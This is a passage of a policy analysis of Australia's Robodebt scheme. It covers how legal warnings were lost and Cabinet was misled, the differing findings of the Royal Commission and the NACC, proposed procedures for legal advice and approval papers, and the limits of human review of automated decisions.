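The legal point had barely changed since 2014, but by 2019 the advice was coming from outside the two departments and recipients were in court. The AGS advice alone had not stopped the Scheme, so the threat of a public ruling probably mattered at least as much as the lawyer's seniority.

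### What in-house lawyers owe, and what they feared

A government lawyer is both a department employee and a member of a profession with its own duties. In its recommendations, the Royal Commission referred to the duty to avoid any compromise to integrity and professional independence, and called for training in how to cite statutes and cases in written advice. Such training seems elementary for lawyers, but Holmes found that the many lawyers who worked on Robodebt had paid very little attention to the legislation that governed it, and she called their approach "remarkably passive".

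Government lawyers also work under the Legal Services Directions, which require agencies to report significant legal issues to the Office of Legal Services Coordination in the Attorney-General's Department. The Directions also cover when agencies must consult each other on legal advice and share it.

In *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, Mulgan (2024) places major responsibility on the heads of the legal divisions, who did not pass on their staff's doubts, and on senior leaders who did not press for an independent opinion. The evidence from January 2017 supports this and also shows why passing on doubts was hard. Musolino described working "around the clock" on ministerial briefs, press queries and the Ombudsman's investigation while Golightly demanded rapid answers. Musolino told the NACC that neither she nor Hutson would have been "brave enough to confront Malisa [Golightly]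 directly".

Rank made it worse, because the lawyers who understood the problem best were furthest from the people who could stop the Scheme. Stipnieks explained that staff below the senior executive level had the real knowledge of social security law, and that people in Musolino's position had little time and relied heavily on those experts.

### The findings on Annette Musolino

In its sealed chapter, the Royal Commission alleged that Musolino had acted dishonestly twice. It alleged that in 2017 she refrained from telling senior executives that averaging was unlawful because she expected that they did not want to hear it. It also alleged that in 2018 she overstated the legal case to Leon, inventing a principle she knew to be false, because she feared her earlier failure would come to light.

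The NACC rejected both allegations in March 2026 and found no corrupt conduct. Its reasons on the 2017 allegation were mostly about what Musolino knew:

- She had recommended a full legal review in writing. The NACC accepted her evidence that she knew legality was an issue but did not yet think there was a "real problem".
- There was no evidence that Gladman had emailed her his advice. She probably received the softened version.
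- She was not a specialist in social security law, and the branch she relied on never told her that the arguments were weak.
- DSS's explanation in March 2017 probably made her less worried.

On the 2018 allegation, the NACC found that the false principle came from Stipnieks's branch, which had repeatedly used it against the Scheme's critics. Leon, an experienced government lawyer, had not spotted the error either. The NACC also gave weight to a June 2018 email in which Musolino proposed inviting the Ombudsman to review the Scheme again. The NACC found it hard to believe that she would have proposed this unless she thought the Scheme was lawful.

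Sara Samios of the Office of Legal Services Coordination told the Royal Commission that Musolino had told her by phone in early 2017 that there were no legal issues to report. The office then did not pursue the matter for more than two years. Musolino did not remember the call and neither woman had made a note of it, so the NACC considered it "at best possible" that the call took place.

The NACC's reasons are persuasive on dishonesty, particularly the written recommendation and the June 2018 email. But the NACC said it was not assessing Musolino's skill and care, so it did not find that she did her job well. The two inquiries agree more about the events than their conclusions suggest. The NACC also inferred that Musolino feared giving Golightly unwelcome advice and so sent Monday's recommendation to Hutson alone.

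The NACC's version is more worrying for anyone designing oversight. If Musolino had been dishonest, replacing her might have solved the problem. But according to the NACC, she was honest and overworked and made the right recommendation, which lapsed because the executive whose programme was in question could reject it.

### A procedure for legal advice

The Commission's recommendations on budget proposals and government lawyers can be put together as a procedure, shown here with their numbers.

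| When | Who must act | What they must produce | Who sees it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before a proposal goes to Cabinet | The department proposing it | A statement of whether the measure needs a change in the law to operate lawfully, separate from any law needed to authorise the spending (15.1) | Other agencies and Cabinet ministers |
| When the proposal circulates | The same department | All legal advice on that question, a statement of whether AGS has reviewed it and agrees, and a checklist that names each legal risk and who advised on it (15.2–15.4) | Other agencies and Cabinet ministers |
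| Whenever the work of DSS and Services Australia overlaps | The department seeking or holding the advice | Consultation with the other department, and disclosure of the advice (19.13) | Both departments |
| Within three months of receiving a draft | The department that received it | A final advice, or a written decision not to finalise it, with reasons (19.5, 19.6) | Anyone who later checks the file |
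| When a significant legal issue arises | The chief counsel | A report to the Office of Legal Services Coordination; both sides keep a record of inquiries and answers (19.9, 19.12) | The Attorney-General |

The other recommendations support this procedure. They would put AGS on the panel that selects each department's chief counsel (19.1), set practice standards and training for the lawyers (19.2–19.4), and simplify the Directions (19.7). They would also fund the coordinating office properly and have it give agencies more guidance (19.8, 19.10, 19.11).

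If these rules had applied in 2015, the DSS advice would have gone to Cabinet with the proposal. But the rules only require a department to state whether AGS agrees with the advice, so a department can comply by stating that AGS has not looked at it. The rules also contain no way to stop a launch. A designer should therefore add a rule that no system begins making decisions until a lawyer outside the department has given final written advice that the process, as built, is lawful. If the advice is that the law must change, the system should not launch until Parliament has changed it.

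A system that is already running needs a faster rule, because at 20,000 letters a week, DHS would have sent about 260,000 in three months. Once lawyers conclude in draft advice that the system is unlawful, the department should pause new decisions and debt recovery that day and seek a senior outside opinion within a fixed number of days. The programme's manager should not be able to refuse that request. The chief counsel should be able to go directly to the secretary, and should have to do so when a manager turns down a recommendation for outside advice.

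The government accepted all of these recommendations in November 2023, but 15.2 only in principle. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the government preferred to give Cabinet concise summaries of legal issues because it thought they would help ministers more than the full advices. Ministers may well read a summary more closely, but the department that wants the measure approved may also write the summary, so the full advice should be attached. The NACC reported in March 2026 that the government had implemented the Commission's recommendations on the budget process.

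Progress on the recommendations about lawyers was uneven when the government responded in 2023:

- **Draft advice:** Both departments had issued guidance. Services Australia told its lawyers to have drafts finalised before anyone relied on them to make decisions, and to record the reason if finalising was not practicable. DSS's guidance called for final advice as soon as practicable. The government's description of these rules does not mention the three-month limit.
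- **Standards and training:** DSS had written new practice documents and was setting up regular training. Services Australia already had practice directions that required training, and was working with DSS on shared courses.
- **Sharing advice:** The chief counsel had updated an arrangement from 2021 and were meeting regularly. The two departments were still writing the duty to consult into their formal agreement.
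- **Central coordination:** The government had committed $5.2 million over the budget period and $1.1 million a year after that. The simpler Directions, the new guidance on sharing advice and the revised charter for chief counsel were still to come.

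## Telling ministers and Cabinet what they are approving

Ministers approved Robodebt on the basis of two documents. The first was DHS's Executive Minute, which Morrison signed on 20 February 2015, agreeing that DHS should develop the proposal and keep working with DSS on changes to policy and legislation. The second was the NPP, which Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved on 25 March. DHS left the Minute's legal warning out of the NPP but kept the plan almost unchanged.

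The comparison below draws on passages quoted by the NACC, the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, and the outline of the minute in *Justice for Robodebt*.

| | Executive Minute, 12 February | NPP, approved 25 March |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned reviews | 866,857 | 866,857 |
| Expected gross savings | $1.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Averaging | Not named, but tax data becomes the primary evidence of income | Not named |
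| How DHS calculates debts | Using tax data "in this way" may need a change of policy | "will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated" |
| New legislation | Necessary, according to DSS | Not necessary |

The minute was not especially clear either. DHS did not explain that the system would divide a person's income evenly across fortnights. It also wrote that both main parts of the package "could be undertaken under existing arrangements", although new legislation would strengthen them. A minister who wanted to avoid legislating could find some reassurance in that. But the Royal Commission thought the description of the tax data was enough to show that DHS meant to use this averaging. It also read the minute as acknowledging that the results were likely to be inaccurate.

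### How DHS changed the wording

DHS's earlier drafts were plainer. In a version sent to Payne's office on 15 January, DHS said the system would replace the "current cumbersome process" of working out income fortnight by fortnight with "an income smoothing methodology". Smoothing was the officials' usual word for averaging. DHS also said the change might need legislation.

DSS objected. In a teleconference on 22 January, Andrew Whitecross, a DSS manager, told Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager responsible for the proposal, that averaging alone could not show an overpayment in a particular fortnight. By Whitecross's account, Withnell did not dispute this but replied that DHS lacked the staff to collect the missing information. He also said DHS would not reach $1.2 billion if it left out small discrepancies and people who had received benefits for only part of the period.

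That afternoon Withnell sent Golightly, his deputy secretary, a new version of the attachment describing the proposal. He had deleted every mention of smoothing, averaging and new legislation. Golightly forwarded it to Campbell, the head of DHS, who replied that the brief was looking "much more 'punchy'" and pointed out a mistyped year.

The next day DSS put the legal point back. Its staff first drafted a comment saying that the proposal fundamentally changed how the welfare system assessed income and that current law did not support it. Golightly asked why DSS could not just say that the proposal needed legislation, and DSS shortened the comment to roughly that. The sentence on legislation that reached Morrison therefore gave DSS's conclusion without its reasons.

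The warning disappeared within a week of Morrison's signature. Serena Wilson, a DSS deputy secretary, told the NACC that around 25 February Golightly told her Morrison wanted the measure to go ahead without new legislation. Golightly did not give evidence to the NACC, and Morrison had agreed in writing that the departments would keep working on legislative change. Wilson said she replied that DSS's "bottom line" was that DHS could not change the way it calculated income without legislation.

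On the morning of 27 February, Withnell met two DSS managers, Murray Kimber and Paul McBride, and told them that a "revised proposal" would not use averaging to calculate debts. Withnell admitted saying this, and McBride confirmed it. Scott Britton, who attended for DHS, said he did not hear this and would have been surprised if he had, because he had always understood averaging to be the essence of the plan.

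After the meeting, Withnell had his staff rewrite the draft NPP. The earlier draft said that the system would use income "equally distributed over the duration of employment". The staff replaced that explanation with an assurance that the calculation would not change, and marked the checklist at the end to show that the proposal needed no legislation. The new draft was ready by 1:37 that afternoon.

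DHS did not redesign the system to match what Cabinet had approved. On 24 April, a month after the approval, a DHS compliance staff member asked a colleague to approve a process that would spread each person's income evenly across all the fortnights of the job.

### Why DSS stopped objecting

Several DSS staff noticed the problem when they received the draft NPP in early March. One wrote that the "NO" beside legislation did not match his understanding. They asked the department's lawyers what legislation the package would need, and a lawyer replied on 4 March that at least some parts would need legislation, depending on the details. The next day Kimber told Britton that the NPP had to mention this. Britton acknowledged the email, but DHS did not add the warning.

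DSS sent another warning through DHS's budget staff, who took three days to forward it, and a further warning apparently never reached the project team. Wilson, who was senior enough to take the matter to her secretary or the minister, said she had seen none of these exchanges. She noticed the assurance about the calculation and the entry on the checklist, and concluded that DHS had accepted DSS's objections. By 24 March, DSS's own list of legislative issues no longer indicated that the income-matching measure needed a change in the law.

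The word "legislation" may have added to the confusion. On 6 March the Australian Government Solicitor advised that the spending in the NPP needed no legislation to authorise it, which is a separate question from whether social security law allowed the debts. The NACC thought the DHS staff might have misread this advice, although Jason Ryman, who worked on the draft, said he had understood the difference.

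### What ministers can be expected to notice

In Australia, ministers answer to Parliament for what their departments do, including decisions they did not make. This convention is called ministerial responsibility, and it is enforced by Parliament and voters, not the courts. Ministers also share responsibility for Cabinet decisions, so they rely on the minister who brings a proposal to describe it accurately. A formal order assigns each Act to a minister, and in early 2015 Morrison was responsible for the social security Acts.

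The convention works only if officials tell ministers what matters and ministers ask about anything that looks wrong. Budget committees make both difficult. Morrison told the NACC that members of the Expenditure Review Committee worked mainly from the "Greens", short summaries of each proposal with comments from the Department of Finance and other central agencies. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks. According to the NACC, members paid little attention to the full proposals attached to the summaries and had to trust that the summaries were accurate.

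A summary can still include an objection. After seeing the summary for this budget, McBride wrote to colleagues that the Department of Finance did not support the measure, though the prime minister's department did. But DHS had left DSS's legal objection out of the NPP, so ministers could not learn of the objection from an accurate summary of it.

Holmes thought Morrison should have noticed anyway, because the NPP reversed the legal position in the minute he had signed a month earlier, without explaining why. She wrote that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not make that obvious inquiry" (quoted in Pascoe, 2023). She also concluded that he "failed to meet his ministerial responsibility to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed" (quoted in the Otago Daily Times).

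The same passage shows that one question might not have been enough. Holmes wrote that if Morrison had asked Wilson about the reversal, Wilson would have told him that DHS had changed its position on averaging. Wilson said she believed this, but it was false. Morrison would also have needed to ask how DHS could review 866,857 cases without averaging and still save almost as much. At the old rate of about 20,000 files a year, the work would have taken more than 40 years. DHS might have replied that computers would speed it up, but it would still have had to explain how a computer could find out what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

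### What the two inquiries found

The Royal Commission criticised Morrison publicly and set out further allegations against him, Campbell and Withnell in its sealed chapter. The NACC quoted those allegations when it published its findings in March 2026.

| Person | Royal Commission, July 2023 | Corruption inquiry, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Withnell | Knew that the NPP omitted averaging and DSS's objection, was central to its wording and did nothing to inform Cabinet | Corrupt conduct: intentionally misled DSS officers |
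| Kathryn Campbell | Was knowingly involved in misleading the Cabinet committee | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison | Allowed Cabinet to be misled; possibly knew, or dishonestly avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |

Some of the difference comes from the questions each inquiry had to answer. The Royal Commission examined how the Scheme came about and who had failed in their duties. It could refer a person to the NACC if it thought its information might raise a corruption issue. The NACC had to decide whether specific acts met a statutory definition of corrupt conduct, and a minister can fail to ask a question the job requires without being corrupt. The definition covers breaches of public trust and conduct that harms the honest or impartial work of public officials.

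The NACC also needed more proof than a referral required. It had to be reasonably satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the conduct had occurred. It followed an approach named after the High Court case *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, under which more serious allegations require stronger evidence.

The documents the NACC obtained from the two departments largely duplicated material the Royal Commission already had. The NACC added testimony, which it took in private over 35 sitting days from the six people referred and 33 other witnesses.

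The case against Withnell is the strongest of the three. Whitecross had explained the legal problem to him in January. In February, Withnell told DSS that averaging was gone and had the draft rewritten the same day, but left the design unchanged. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's (NACC) finding is narrower than the Royal Commission's because it concerns what he did to DSS officers, not to Cabinet. But DSS was the department best placed to stop the proposal, and his assurance helped persuade Wilson that it no longer needed to. The NACC did not refer him for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

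The records on Campbell are less conclusive. She received the January draft that described smoothing and DHS's doubts about the law. Later drafts sent to her omitted the word "smoothing", and the copy of the NPP she received on 11 March contained the assurance that the calculation would not change. She told the NACC she could not recall Golightly saying that DSS had dropped its demand for legislation. The NACC could not establish whether she attended the Cabinet committee's meeting. She had the information she needed to question the NPP, but the records do not show that she knew it was misleading.

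The inquiries disagree about Morrison's conduct as well as the definition of corruption. The Canberra Times reported that he rejected the Royal Commission's criticisms when its report came out. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the NACC's findings and quoted deputy commissioner Kilgour's conclusion. She did not accept that he should have realised the NPP was misleading. She wrote that he, like other ministers, had relied on his department, the NPP and the Green Brief, as he was expected to. She blamed both departments, "particularly" DSS, for failing to warn ministers that the measure needed legislation.

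The Royal Commission and Kilgour differ on how far a minister must check what officials provide. According to Pearls and Irritations' *Ministerial responsibilities and Robodebt*, the Commission considered that ministerial responsibility obliged Morrison to detect and stop anything misleading in his Cabinet submission. Kilgour's view fairly describes how ministers handle dozens of proposals in a few weeks, and it is a sound reason not to infer dishonesty. It is less convincing on whether Morrison should have noticed the misleading content, because he had signed the minute recording DSS's contrary view only 33 days before the committee met.

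Morrison also argues that history would have been very different if DSS had not withheld its advice that the Scheme required legislation. DSS did fail to get its March warnings to ministers. But he already knew DSS's view from the February minute, so he lacked only the reasoning behind it and an explanation of the change.

The inquiries also differ on another part of Morrison's evidence. He said he was told that DHS had an established practice of averaging when a recipient did not respond and it had no other evidence. The Royal Commission found this untrue. The NACC, as quoted by Morrison, found that DHS did have a longstanding practice of averaging, as a last resort after a thorough examination by a compliance officer. That finding makes his account more plausible, but the Scheme was not a continuation of the old practice, because DHS planned to remove the thorough examination.

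### Savings and the budget timetable

DHS needed large savings from this measure because, as officials wrote in the January draft, they would "more than off-set the cost of all other proposals". DSS advised using a lower figure than $1.2 billion because that was the most DHS could hope to recover, not a realistic estimate. Golightly agreed to make DSS's changes, but the $1.2 billion figure stayed in the minute.

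The need for legislation threatened those savings. The debts concerned past years, so Parliament would have had to change the rules retrospectively. Whitecross called this "pretty fatal" in a draft email, and the Royal Commission thought such a law would certainly have met opposition from Parliament and the public. When Payne discussed the brief with Golightly by telephone on 2 February, her notes included the question of what the government could do without legislating.

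Officials in both departments avoided questions that might have stopped the proposal. Just after the teleconference on 22 January, one of Ryman's staff asked him to approve a request for legal advice on whether anything prevented DHS from using averaged income in this way. He told her to hold off, writing "I think we are very safe". Two DSS officers told the NACC how they had reacted when they first heard the idea in October 2014. One found it laughable and the other wanted to swear, but neither told DHS. In November 2014, Kimber wrote that the idea had "sounded OK" as a broad concept, which is probably closer to the impression DHS took away.

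The timetable left little time to fix any of this. Britton learned on Wednesday 25 February that the NPP was due the following Monday, and told his directors that getting it costed and supported by then was "unprecedented". DSS staff gave their lawyers two days to advise on the whole package. The prime minister's department then asked DHS to cut the NPP to three pages plus the checklist. On the evening of 9 March, Campbell cleared the costing for the Department of Finance 46 minutes after her staff emailed it.

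Speed explains why DSS's warnings arrived late or not at all, but not why DHS left out averaging, since the draft already described the method and staff spent time that Friday removing the description. Such speed is not unusual. In a July 2023 message released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024), its secretary told staff that officials can develop some NPPs quite quickly and settle the details of implementation after the government first considers them. Settling details later may be reasonable for staffing plans or software contracts, but in an automated debt scheme the formula determines who owes money, so ministers need to see it before they approve anything.

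### What an approval paper should state

The Royal Commission's budget recommendations do not require a department to describe the calculation itself. An approval paper for an automated system should do that, and should include enough other information for a minister to see what could go wrong. DHS could have written such a paper in March 2015 from what officials in the two departments already knew:

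| Subject | What DHS could have told Cabinet |
| --- | --- |
| Method | If a recipient does not supply other figures, the system will divide the employer's total evenly across the fortnights and use the result to calculate a debt. |
| Legal basis | The Social Security Act uses income for each fortnight. DHS believes section 1068-G8 permits averaging, but has no legal advice that it covers this process. |
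| Dissenting advice | DSS's policy staff advise that averaging does not accord with the Act, and its lawyers that it may not. DSS says the measure needs legislation. |
| Error estimate | In tests, averaged debts differed from manually calculated ones in just over 95 per cent of cases. A separate DHS analysis found that averaging increased debts by 13 per cent. DHS does not know how many people who owe nothing would receive a bill. |
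| Role of staff | In most cases no officer will check the file or contact the employer before the system raises a debt. |

All of this fits on one page, so the three-page limit would not have kept it out. It should also appear in the summary, since few ministers will open the attachments. The department that gave the dissenting advice should approve the wording of its entry. Under that rule, Golightly could still have asked DSS to tone down its comments, but DHS could not have removed them on the basis of a conversation.

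The paper should list what has changed since ministers last saw the proposal and explain why. If the legal position has reversed, the paper should identify the official who changed it and the change in the system that justifies the reversal. When a minister gives an instruction by telephone or through an official, such as Morrison's reported wish to avoid legislation, the department should confirm it in writing with the minister's office before redrafting anything.

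Cabinet's approval should cover only the method described to it, and any extension should require a new statement of the method and its results so far. In November 2015 DHS proposed extending the income matching to two more years and another 780,000 people, and wrote that this required no change in legislation or policy. The government announced the extension that December. Wilson recalled that Kimber asked her around then whether DSS should raise any concerns with the minister. She told him, in effect, that the government wanted to do it, and DSS raised no concerns.

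## Giving human reviewers the power to change the outcome

The savings that Cabinet approved in 2015 depended on taking compliance officers out of most reviews. Yet for much of the Scheme, DHS had a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks each automated decision before it takes effect. Staff ran the manual version for a year before the online platform opened, and DHS brought in many more after the platform failed. It raised debts from averaged income in both periods. The common lesson that Robodebt lacked a human in the loop does not account for these periods. IDM quotes Raymond Sun, a lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills, who called that lesson "basically the key message" of the Commission's report.

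### What compliance officers could change

Before 2015, an officer had several chances to discover that a recipient owed nothing. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the Commission's overview, which describes the steps. The table compares them with the OCI.

| Step before 2015 | What it could reveal | Under the OCI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose about 20,000 files a year | The mismatch was too small or doubtful to pursue | DHS sent 20,000 letters a week |
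| Read the file | DHS already had an explanation for the mismatch | In most cases no officer read it |
| Contact the recipient | The job had ended, or the hours had varied | A letter directed the recipient to a website |
| Require pay details from the employer | What the person had earned, and when | The recipient had to find the payslips |
| Decide whether there was a debt | DHS had paid the right amount | The system averaged the income and raised a debt |

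These inquiries often changed the result. In 2009–10, about a quarter showed that the payment had been correct. Officers sometimes averaged income, but according to the Attorney-General's Department summary, they usually had other information suggesting the average was reliable.

The drawback was that DHS did not follow up most mismatches. The officials behind Robodebt seem to have assumed that the government could collect a large sum from those files.

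### Staff who applied the averaging rule

The Commission found that the manual version dramatically increased DHS's use of averaging, a year before the online system existed. Services Australia lists this version as the PAYG Manual Intervention Process.

After the criticism of early 2017, Tudge had DHS add a manual step before it averaged anyone's income. From February to August that year, DHS also suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review. Renee Leon, then DHS secretary, told the Commission that the government had to give up on doing almost all reviews online and let recipients speak to someone by telephone. The government did not want to hire more public servants for this, so in 2018 DHS began using labour hire workers.

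These changes probably helped some people. About 80 per cent of the letters DHS sent in the second half of 2016 ended in a debt, compared with about 52 per cent under Employment Income Confirmation, the version that replaced the OCI. The fall may be partly because more recipients found someone to accept their evidence, although DHS changed other parts of the process too. But DHS still used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of the debts it raised between 2017–18 and 2019–20. It continued to treat an average as sufficient proof, so a staff member could complete the manual step correctly and still produce an unlawful debt.

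This history helps settle how much of the harm was due to automation. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, compared the Scheme to giving a task to an underqualified employee and blamed people's poor judgement about what the machine could do. Ilyushina is right not to blame the machine, but a better-qualified employee could not have done the task either, because nobody can work out someone's fortnightly earnings from an annual total.

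The unlawful averaging rule was the main cause of the wrong debts, and automation was the main reason there were so many. Without automation, DHS would have had something like the 2015 manual programme, which raised unlawful debts only as fast as staff could process them. If DHS had automated the programme without averaging, the system could still have found mismatches and sent letters, but DHS could not have billed anyone until it had fortnightly income figures. Many people would still have received worrying letters about old jobs, but far fewer would have received false debts. Automation also took the work away from the officers most likely to notice that a debt made no sense.

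### Income apportionment

Centrelink used another unlawful calculation, income apportionment, for much longer, mostly in years when officers investigated mismatches by hand. Legal Aid NSW explains in its *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026) that Centrelink averaged a person's employment income across more than one fortnight, usually because a payslip covered parts of two Centrelink fortnights and did not show which days the person had worked. Legal Aid NSW dates the practice from at least 2003 to 2020. In the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*, ministers date it from the early 1990s and call it "a genuine misinterpretation of the law".

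The mistake resembled Robodebt's but was usually milder. Centrelink typically had payslips and might assign some income to the wrong fortnight, whereas Robodebt could spread the pay from a short job across a whole year.

The courts never had to decide whether apportionment was lawful. According to O'Donovan (2026, *Sydney Law Review*), the government conceded in 2023 that it had been unlawful from at least 2003. DSS then proposed a "receipt method", which counts income in the fortnight a person receives it rather than when they earn it. Matthew Chaplin, who had a youth allowance debt, challenged the new method. The Full Federal Court was not asked about apportionment because the department had already conceded the point, according to *The ghost of Robodebt* (University of Sydney, 2025).

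In July 2025 a majority of that court allowed the receipt method where no evidence showed when the person had earned the money. The High Court of Australia dismissed Chaplin's appeal on 17 June 2026 (*Chaplin v. Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor*) in a unanimous ruling (Department of Social Services, *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision*, 2026). It held that a decision-maker who cannot determine when someone earned or derived income must count it in the fortnight in which they are satisfied the person received it (The Lawyer Mag, *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case*, 2026). The department therefore won on how to recalculate the debts, but its concession about the original calculations still stands.

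According to an official estimate from October 2024, released through Right to Know, at least 5.3 million debts might be affected. These debts belonged to 2.9 million people and totalled $4.3 billion. The estimate counts debts from payments and periods in which apportionment was likely, so the number affected could be smaller. Ministers said the median affected debt was $330. People can apply for a payment of up to $600 for each eligible debt.

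For most of those years, Centrelink had officers who read files, spoke to recipients and obtained pay records. Their work did not expose the error, probably because they had learned the wrong rule. If so, a careful officer would have repeated the mistake in every file.

### What frontline staff saw

In the manual version of Robodebt, some staff recognised that the rule was wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, became concerned that the process did not collect the information she needed to investigate a discrepancy and calculate a debt. In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and the department's Compliance Help Desk, then raised the matter with her assistant director and director. In a message quoted by Macdonald, she wrote that staff were being told to "ignore evidence that no debt exists" and added that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act".

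On 25 January 2017, Kathryn Campbell, then secretary of DHS, told staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated and recovered debts. DHS had given Cabinet a similar assurance in 2015. Taylor emailed Campbell that there had been "a very dramatic change within the last 18 months" in all three. According to Macdonald, she did so because she was worried that others were misleading the secretary. The Attorney-General's Department summary dates Taylor's email to the same day as Campbell's, while Macdonald dates it to February. The Commission found that Campbell's assurance was false and that she had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

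Other staff described pressure not to raise such concerns. One compliance officer, who worked on the Scheme from May to December 2015, gave evidence under the pseudonym Craig Simpson. According to the news report *Robodebt royal commission*, he described a "total obsession" with performance targets and said managers effectively told staff to "shut up" if they raised concerns. SBS reported that a later public service inquiry found people in DHS often saw criticism as delaying government policy. The inquiry also found that employees felt unable to raise risks because senior leaders were intimidating.

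DHS also told officers to direct recipients online. An officer was supposed to send a caller back to the website even if a short conversation might have revealed that a job had ended in December. Some staff told the Commission they felt at risk of making wrong decisions and giving wrong advice. From early 2017 their union raised members' concerns with ministers and executives, but got little meaningful response. The Commission did not assume that the staff who came forward were typical, but Taylor's emails are strong evidence because she wrote them at the time and described the flaw accurately.

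The Commission recommended that Services Australia genuinely consult frontline staff when it designs programmes (Recommendation 13.1). It also recommended better ways for these staff to give feedback and a process for managers to review and answer it (Recommendation 13.2). The government told the Commission that the agency had already introduced training on how to escalate issues.

These measures might have helped staff who did not know where to take a concern, but Taylor took hers to the secretary and DHS still kept raising debts. Staff therefore also need the power to put a case on hold. If an officer records that the evidence contradicts the system's result, the agency should not issue the debt until someone with the authority to change it has answered in writing.

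### Four conditions for an effective review

A reviewer can correct an automated decision only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The reviewer has the underlying evidence, or can demand it. For a welfare debt, that means pay records for the fortnights in question. Staff on the manual version often had only an employer's total and a recipient who had not replied.

2. The reviewer knows the legal test. Someone outside the project should write it down, separately from the instructions for operating the system. Otherwise staff may learn the system's rule and take it for the law, as seems to have happened with apportionment.

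3. The reviewer has enough time to read the evidence and make inquiries. Targets should not penalise an officer for closing a case with no debt.

4. The reviewer may override the result. They should be able to change or cancel the decision themselves, and the system should record that they did so and why.

A reviewer who sees only the system's own output has no grounds for disagreeing with it, so the power to override it is of little use. Taylor understood the problem but could not override the system, because her instructions were to raise the debt.

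Officials sometimes defend an automated system by saying that a human remains involved. When critics called automated disability assessments "Roboplanning", the minister responsible, Bill Shorten, rejected the comparison with Robodebt. He said the assessments kept a human in the loop and allowed manual changes to people's plans, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Being able to change a plan is important, but his answer doesn't specify what evidence the reviewer sees or how long they have to consider it.

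### The staff a review requires

The number of reviewers a system needs depends on its volume and on how long a proper check takes:

> full-time reviewers = cases per week × hours per case ÷ hours worked per week

DHS sent 20,000 letters a week. If each check took 30 minutes, reviewing every case would take 10,000 hours a week. That would require about 267 full-time staff working 37.5 hours a week, before allowing for leave, training or supervision.

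Half an hour is an assumption, and probably too low for an investigation like the old ones. It might be enough to read a file and telephone the recipient, but obtaining payroll records from an employer and recalculating each fortnight would often take longer. The staff needed rise in proportion:

| Time per case | Hours per week | Full-time staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 1,667 | 44 |
| 30 minutes | 10,000 | 267 |
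| 3 hours | 60,000 | 1,600 |

The same formula can show when reviewers have too little time for a real review. If an agency says that 50 people check 20,000 decisions a week, each reviewer has less than six minutes per decision. That may be enough time to confirm that the name and amount are correct, but not to find out whether a person worked irregular shifts five years ago.

An agency could reduce the workload by reviewing only cases in which it has no fortnightly income figures. At the OCI's rate of averaging, that would have been about 76 per cent of cases, or 15,200 a week. Reviewing them would still have required about 203 staff at half an hour per case. These were also Robodebt's hardest cases, because someone still had to find the missing records.

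Including these costs would have undermined DHS's forecast savings. The Commission noted that nobody knows how many of the recovered debts cost more to recover than they brought in. If DHS had estimated review time realistically, it would have faced that question before the launch. Under the old practice, DHS had already settled it by limiting investigations to the number staff could do.

An agency should therefore issue only as many decisions as its reviewers can properly check. If the review queue grows, the system should issue fewer decisions, because otherwise managers will be tempted to shorten the checks.

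### Whether reviewers notice errors

Even reviewers who meet all four conditions may miss mistakes. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, raised this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), before large language models were in wide use. Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms and cited research suggesting that people could not reliably do what the policies expected of them. He argued that by promising oversight anyway, the policies made it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and to blame the people operating them when something went wrong.

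Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case before the agency could go ahead. Under this proposal, DHS would have had to show that staff could identify false debts, instead of leaving recipients to prove them false.

A more recent experiment supports Green's doubts about reviewers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The doctors were randomly divided into two groups, one given advice without deliberate errors and the other given advice with errors planted in three of the cases. Average diagnostic accuracy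 was 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second. The doctors were free to reject the advice and had the expertise to judge it, but the errors still lowered their scores.

The study was small and used written cases instead of real patients. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone. It does show that experts who are free to disagree can still miss errors.

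The effort needed to make a correction also affects whether reviewers make it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues, in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Requiring some participants to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who viewed it favourably.

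Labelling is far simpler than deciding a welfare debt, and the participants were not officials responsible for real cases. Still, the result suggests a problem with asking reviewers to justify every override. If approving a decision takes one click and rejecting it takes a form and a manager's signature, a busy reviewer will probably approve more wrong decisions. An agency could ask for a short reason in either case, so disagreeing takes no more work than agreeing.

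Unlike Taylor, who noticed the Robodebt error but could not act on it, the doctors in these experiments often missed errors they could have corrected. An agency needs to check for both problems. Before launch, it can give reviewers past cases that include known errors and measure how many they correct, to judge how far it can safely rely on them. If 4,000 of 20,000 weekly decisions were wrong and reviewers corrected three-quarters of those errors, the agency would still send out 1,000 wrong decisions a week, so it would need to fix the system before relying on review.

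### The aged care assessment tool

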